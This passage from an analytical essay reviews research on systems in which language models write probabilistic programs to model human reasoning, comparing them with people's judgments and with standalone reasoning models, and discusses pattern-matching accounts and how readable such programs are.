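The error may also be specific to the language model, since the comparison included only Llama-3.1-70B, from 2024. The researchers wanted tests with leading reasoning models, which they expected both to answer better on their own and to write better programs inside an MSA. Another option is to train a language model for this kind of inference, as in *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026).

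### Smooth answers and sharp opinions

The averages don't show how the answers are distributed. People's answers tend to cluster at a few points on the scale. The baselines' answers also cluster, but often in the wrong places. The prototype's answers are more often in the right region, but their distribution is smoother and more uncertain than people's.

Part of this difference may come from sample size. In Experiments 1 and 2, the prototype produced 10,000 values per question, from 1,000 runs of each of ten programs, while people gave about 125 clicks and each baseline gave 50 numbers. Small samples look more uneven even when they come from a smooth distribution. Drawing only five values from each program would make the comparison fairer.

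The researchers also found that the prototype's answers often varied too little, particularly in canoe racing. This is compatible with the finding that they were too uncertain, because each program may give a broad range of answers while all ten programs give nearly the same range. People may do the reverse, each holding a fairly definite view that differs from other people's. Every participant clicked five times, so the researchers could test this explanation with the existing data by comparing the spread of each person's clicks with the differences between people.

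## How much the explicit program contributes

Wong and colleagues suggest two reasons why the prototype matched people better than the language-model-only baselines did. The first is that a program answers all eight questions from the same simulated tournaments, which keeps its answers consistent, while a language model's eight answers may contradict each other. If people's answers are consistent, a consistent system should match them more closely. The second is that writing a program puts more weight on causes, such as who rowed with whom, and less on the wording of the story.

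The consistency cited in the first explanation can only have helped indirectly. If somebody shuffled the prototype's values for Peyton's strength so they no longer matched up with its values for Peyton's effort, the consistency would be gone, but R² and the Wasserstein distance would stay the same. Consistency may have helped, for instance, because a system that weighs all the match results together gets each separate answer closer to people's.

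Rewriting the stories would test the second explanation. For example, "Blake and Casey beat Peyton and Avery" could become "Peyton and Avery lost to Blake and Casey." If a baseline's answers change with the wording and people's don't, wording is part of the problem. If rewording makes no difference, but the baseline rates the losing pair as both stronger and harder-working than the pair that beat them, the problem is consistency.

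It is also unclear which part of the program helps. An MSA first writes down a causal structure and then calculates with it, but a language model could write down the structure without doing the calculation.

### A written model without the calculation

*Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models...* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025), whose coauthors include Wong, Collins, Brooke-Wilson and Tenenbaum, studies how people work out what somebody else wants or believes. It presents an MSA called LIRAS, which separates writing a model from reasoning with it. LIRAS receives a written description and an animation of a figure moving around a grid. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a lightweight Google model that can read images, writes code for the rules of this small world and for what the figure might want, believe or find costly. It also translates each frame of the animation into code, one grid square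 at a time. An inference engine then infers the figure's goals from its moves.

The engine assumes that people mostly take efficient routes. The probability of an action is proportional to e^Q, where Q estimates how well the action serves the figure's goal. In a made-up example, a player at a junction wants either gem A or gem B, with equal probability. Turning right is the short way to B. Turning the wrong way for either gem lowers Q by 2. The player turns right:

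```
P(right | wants B)  =  1 / (1 + e^-2)          =  0.88
P(right | wants A)  =  e^-2 / (1 + e^-2)       =  0.12
P(wants B | right)  =  0.88 / (0.88 + 0.12)    =  0.88
```

Adding a rule that keys can be used more than once lets the key on the right also open the door to gem A, so turning right becomes the short way to both gems. The probability that someone who wants A turns right rises to 0.88, and the probability that the player wants B falls to 0.50.

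Ying and colleagues showed people animations like this under different rules. When each key worked only once, people thought the player in one animation was probably after gem B. When they read that keys were reusable, they rated A and B about equally likely, and LIRAS shifted in the same way. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model that answered without an MSA, rated the two gems about equally under the first rule and favoured B under the second. This comes close to a test of causes against wording, since the two versions use the same animation and differ only in one rule. This is one example, but o3 also did noticeably worse than LIRAS across all 16 mazes with reusable keys.

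The 110 mazes were in five sets, with 20 participants recruited for each. Two older experiments supplied published average answers for 78 animations of a student choosing a food truck and 47 of an astronaut crossing different kinds of terrain. The table gives correlations with people's average answers. In the third column, Gemini wrote the same kind of model as in LIRAS but then answered the questions itself, without the inference engine.

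| Judgment | LIRAS | Written model, no engine | Gemini alone | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food trucks: beliefs | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.52 |
| Food trucks: desires | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| Astronaut: rewards | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Astronaut: costs | 0.75 | −0.08 | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| Mazes: basic rules | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Mazes: two keys per door | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.73 |
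| Mazes: reusable keys | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| Mazes: key and door colours differ | 0.74 | −0.11 | 0.12 | 0.79 |
| Mazes: two players | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.81 |

Removing the engine lowered the correlation in every row, mostly by a lot. A written model alone made little difference for the food trucks and the astronaut. It may have helped in four of the five sets of mazes, although the confidence intervals overlap. So for Gemini 2.0 Flash, most of the benefit came from the calculation. Attention to causal structure can't fully explain the benefit, because Gemini still answered badly after writing the structure down.

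In four of the five sets of mazes, o3 matched people about as well as LIRAS did, and it did slightly better on the astronaut's costs. Ying and colleagues therefore overstate their results when they write in their abstract that LIRAS outperforms state-of-the-art models in all domains. o3 dates from 2025, and a language model that calculates better on its own has less to gain from an engine, so a result for Gemini 2.0 Flash may not hold for newer models.

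The researchers also built LIRAS's engine themselves, on the assumption that people act efficiently, and the instructions listed every action the figure could take. Ying and colleagues point out that people can often infer such rules for themselves, for instance that nobody walks through buildings. The study is therefore good evidence about inference within a model, but much weaker evidence about working out what the model should include.

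### Training on the programs' answers

Programs can also contribute before anyone asks a question. In *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, four Princeton researchers used an MSA-like pipeline to produce training data. A language model made up scenarios with questions, a language model wrote a probabilistic program for each scenario, and the researchers ran the programs to get posteriors. The full collection has nearly 60,000 questions across 14,912 scenarios, which are split roughly evenly among sports, healthcare and other fields.

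They then trained two small models, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen 2 with 7 billion, to reproduce the posteriors. Each answer is a whole number on a scale from 0 to 100. If a program puts a probability p_k on the number k, and the model gives it the probability q_k, training reduces this quantity:

```
loss  =  − sum over k of  p_k × log q_k
```

The loss is lowest when the two distributions are identical. A model trained this way learns how uncertain to be as well as which answer is best. Training on only the mean of each posterior gave worse results on nearly all the outside benchmarks.

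The researchers compared the model's judgments with people's on sports stories whose tournament patterns did not occur in the training data. The R² with people was 0.509 before training and 0.775 after it, almost the same as the 0.769 reached by the programs from the original MSA. The researchers report these figures for a single model, which they don't name in the text, though their example of the effect of training uses Llama.

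The trained model reads a story and answers directly, and it does as well as a system that writes and runs code using a language model almost nine times as large. One could conclude that people's judgments need no explicit program. One could also point out that the model learned its answers from programs. Both can be true of the trained model, but they suggest different things about people. A high R² is consistent with the MSA hypothesis, according to which a person builds a model when the situation arises. It is also consistent with a person having learned quick judgments from many earlier situations and building a model only when those judgments don't apply.

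It would help to know whether the programs were necessary for the training. As a sensible control, the researchers trained another copy of Llama on answers that Gemini 3.1 Pro gave directly. But they scored this copy by its distance from the programs' posteriors, which obviously favors a model trained on such posteriors. The R² figures comparing models with people don't include this control.

The same problem affects the result for Gemini 3.1 Pro itself, which had a larger error on this measure than Llama did before any training. The error is the distance from what the programs calculated, so it shows that Gemini disagreed with the programs, but Gemini could still be closer to people. The instructions also asked only for a number.

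The programs are also not always a good standard. In one published example, Tariq and Leo win their first two doubles matches in a pickleball tournament, then narrowly lose the third to Sarah and Maya in a howling wind after a day in the sun. The question is how likely Tariq and Leo would be to win a rematch comfortably on a calm, cool morning. The program's answer is 0, which is a bad training target for this question whatever the cause. The program may have treated a comfortable win as impossible, or it may have used the scale for other questions, where a low number favours the first team.

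A smaller test bears on whether the trained model follows causes. The researchers changed one story a step at a time, by reversing a result or swapping two players, so that an athlete called Jamal looked a little stronger in each of eight versions. Both the untrained and the trained model raised their estimates of Jamal's strength. The untrained model's estimates levelled off towards the end, while the trained model's kept rising by one or two points per step and stayed closer to the program's. The model was already somewhat sensitive to evidence before training, and the programs seem to have refined that sensitivity.

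### Everyday inferences without a program

Llama 3 is old and small, so it matters whether larger reasoning models also differ from people. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) tested eight of them, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each of the 210 items gives one fact and one possible consequence, such as a drought and crops perishing. Between 25 and 30 people rated the likelihood of each consequence from 0 to 100, and each model rated it 30 times.

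The models agreed with people about consequences that were very likely or very unlikely. They rarely gave ratings in the middle of the scale, and their ratings almost never varied as much as people's. On a sample of 30 items, telling the models to reason for longer made no significant difference to their median answers. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes output more random, often made the models produce endless nonsense before their ratings reached a human-like spread.

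Part of this gap is unsurprising, because asking one model 30 times is more like asking one person 30 times than asking 30 people. Kamath and colleagues also pooled the answers of all eight models, which is a fairer comparison with a group. Pooling brought the distribution closer to people's, but a second group of people matched the first more closely than the pooled models did.

This is evidence that reasoning models alone don't reproduce human uncertainty, but it doesn't show that programs would. The study didn't include an MSA, and each item asks for only one judgment, which leaves a program little to keep consistent. The 2025 prototype's answers also varied too little. A program can represent one reasoner's uncertainty very well without representing the differences between people.

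### The pattern-matching view

In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) doubt that people use abstract models for this kind of reasoning at all. On their view, people respond to the whole content of a problem by relating it to familiar patterns, and language models resemble people because they do the same. If so, irrelevant details should often mislead people, whereas someone using an abstract model should be able to ignore them.

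They gave 433 short problems to 142 people and 46 language models. Each problem had a blank and two completions to choose from. In one problem, the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets either warmer or colder. The intended answer is colder, but people often chose warmer. Overall, people answered 71 per cent of the problems correctly. Gemma 4 12B, the model that fitted people's answers best, answered 61 per cent correctly and tended to do worse on the same categories as people did, with a correlation of 0.89 across categories and question formats.

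Changing a single noun could greatly change the answers. When coffee replaced the soup on the table, 79 per cent of people correctly chose "colder", but fewer than 1 per cent did when stew replaced it. Inattention doesn't explain such errors well, because people in a second group tended to repeat their mistakes when they saw the same problem again.

The researchers then examined the language models' attention heads, components that pass information between words. For each head, they replaced its activity on one problem with its activity on a slightly different problem and measured how much the model's answer changed. Some heads responded more to irrelevant content, such as whether the object north of Ali is a painting or a mountain, and others to the relation itself, such as north or south. Switching off the content heads quickly reduced the model's resemblance to people, while switching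 off the relation heads reduced it less than switching off heads at random.

The behavioural results challenge the view that people routinely reason with clean, abstract models. The results about attention heads are harder to apply to people because they show how Gemma and similar models come to resemble people, and two systems can make the same mistakes for different reasons. The method also ranked heads by the difference between the two kinds of response, so a head that mattered a lot for both would rank high in neither group.

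An MSA could also make the stew mistake. Stew is usually on a stove, so the language model that builds the ad hoc model might put the stew there, and correct inference would then predict that it is warmer. The mistake would come from choosing what goes into the model, which in the 2025 prototype is a kind of pattern matching. People may also assume that nobody would mention the stove unless it mattered, as they seemed to in the earlier block study when a description mentioned the edge of the table.

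One could separate the two views by asking the people who chose "warmer" further questions, such as where the pot is and whether the stew might burn. Answers that all follow from a pot on the stove would show that they were reasoning consistently about the wrong scene, while answers that don't fit together would be better explained by pattern matching. Studdiford and Lupyan asked their second group to justify their repeated answers in writing, and those justifications might already contain some of this evidence.

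In their results, DeepSeek-R1 answered 90 per cent of the problems correctly and GPT-5.2 answered 87 per cent, but both matched people's pattern of answers less well than Gemma did, because they avoided many of the mistakes people usually make. Putting a stronger language model into an MSA may therefore make its programs more accurate but its answers less like people's.

Tenenbaum argues that the ability to model the world must come before language, because mice find their way around objects and infants learn about the physical world without having learned anything from text. Language then makes that ability far more flexible by letting people retrieve, combine and share pieces of models. On this account, language models are good models of how people use language but not of thought as a whole. Tenenbaum supports this partly with their uneven results. GPT-5.2, for example, got a perfect score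 on a hard high-school mathematics contest but less than 75 per cent on one for eight- to ten-year-olds. Such results go out of date quickly and concern machines, so the evidence from infants and animals is more durable.

That evidence supports the idea that some modelling happens without words. It does not settle whether an adult who reads about a canoe race builds a probabilistic model of it, as the MSA hypothesis requires. Pattern matching could coexist with an older ability to model physical objects, and Studdiford and Lupyan accept that people can represent abstract causes when they stop to think. The prototype also reverses Tenenbaum's order of development, since all its information about rowing or injuries comes from a language model trained on text. Tenenbaum treats the language model as a stand-in for human memory and leaves open whether the architecture resembles the brain at all.

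### Reading and correcting the assumptions

An explicit program might be worth having even if people don't reason with one, because it is readable. In the medical study, Collins and colleagues aim for clinical predictions that doctors can verify, from a system that shows how it reasons under uncertainty. Tenenbaum hopes for AI systems that think alongside people and need much less data and energy, since the language model has to understand language but not do all the reasoning.

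The claim about efficiency has some support, since LIRAS matched or beat o3 on most judgments with a lightweight model. But LIRAS needed repeated attempts to get code that ran, and rejection sampling made the 2025 prototype slow.

The claim about verification is well founded. A program's odd answer can be traced to particular lines of code and changed by editing them. A language model's answer may not depend on its written reasoning in this way. Kamath and colleagues read 100 samples of such reasoning and found that 90 compared alternative outcomes, much as a careful person might, but they caution that the text may not reflect how the model reached its rating.

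Researchers found the faulty canoe and medical programs by reading the code, but they knew the programming language and had built the system. A doctor with a patient waiting is in a different position, and four descriptions of chest pain are too few to show that doctors could find such mistakes in practice. Researchers could test this by planting errors in the programs and measuring how many the doctors caught, compared with doctors who saw only a language model's written reasoning.

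Omissions would probably be the hardest errors to catch. For the patient with a clicking noise in the chest, six of the ten working programs did not list a collapsed lung. A doctor checking one of those six would find no wrong line to correct and would have to think of the missing diagnosis without help from the program.

Training a language model on program posteriors gives up much of this advantage. The Princeton researchers' trained model fit people's judgments as closely as the original programs did. But it answers without producing a program, so a user who doubts its estimate of Jamal's strength has no stated assumptions to inspect or change.
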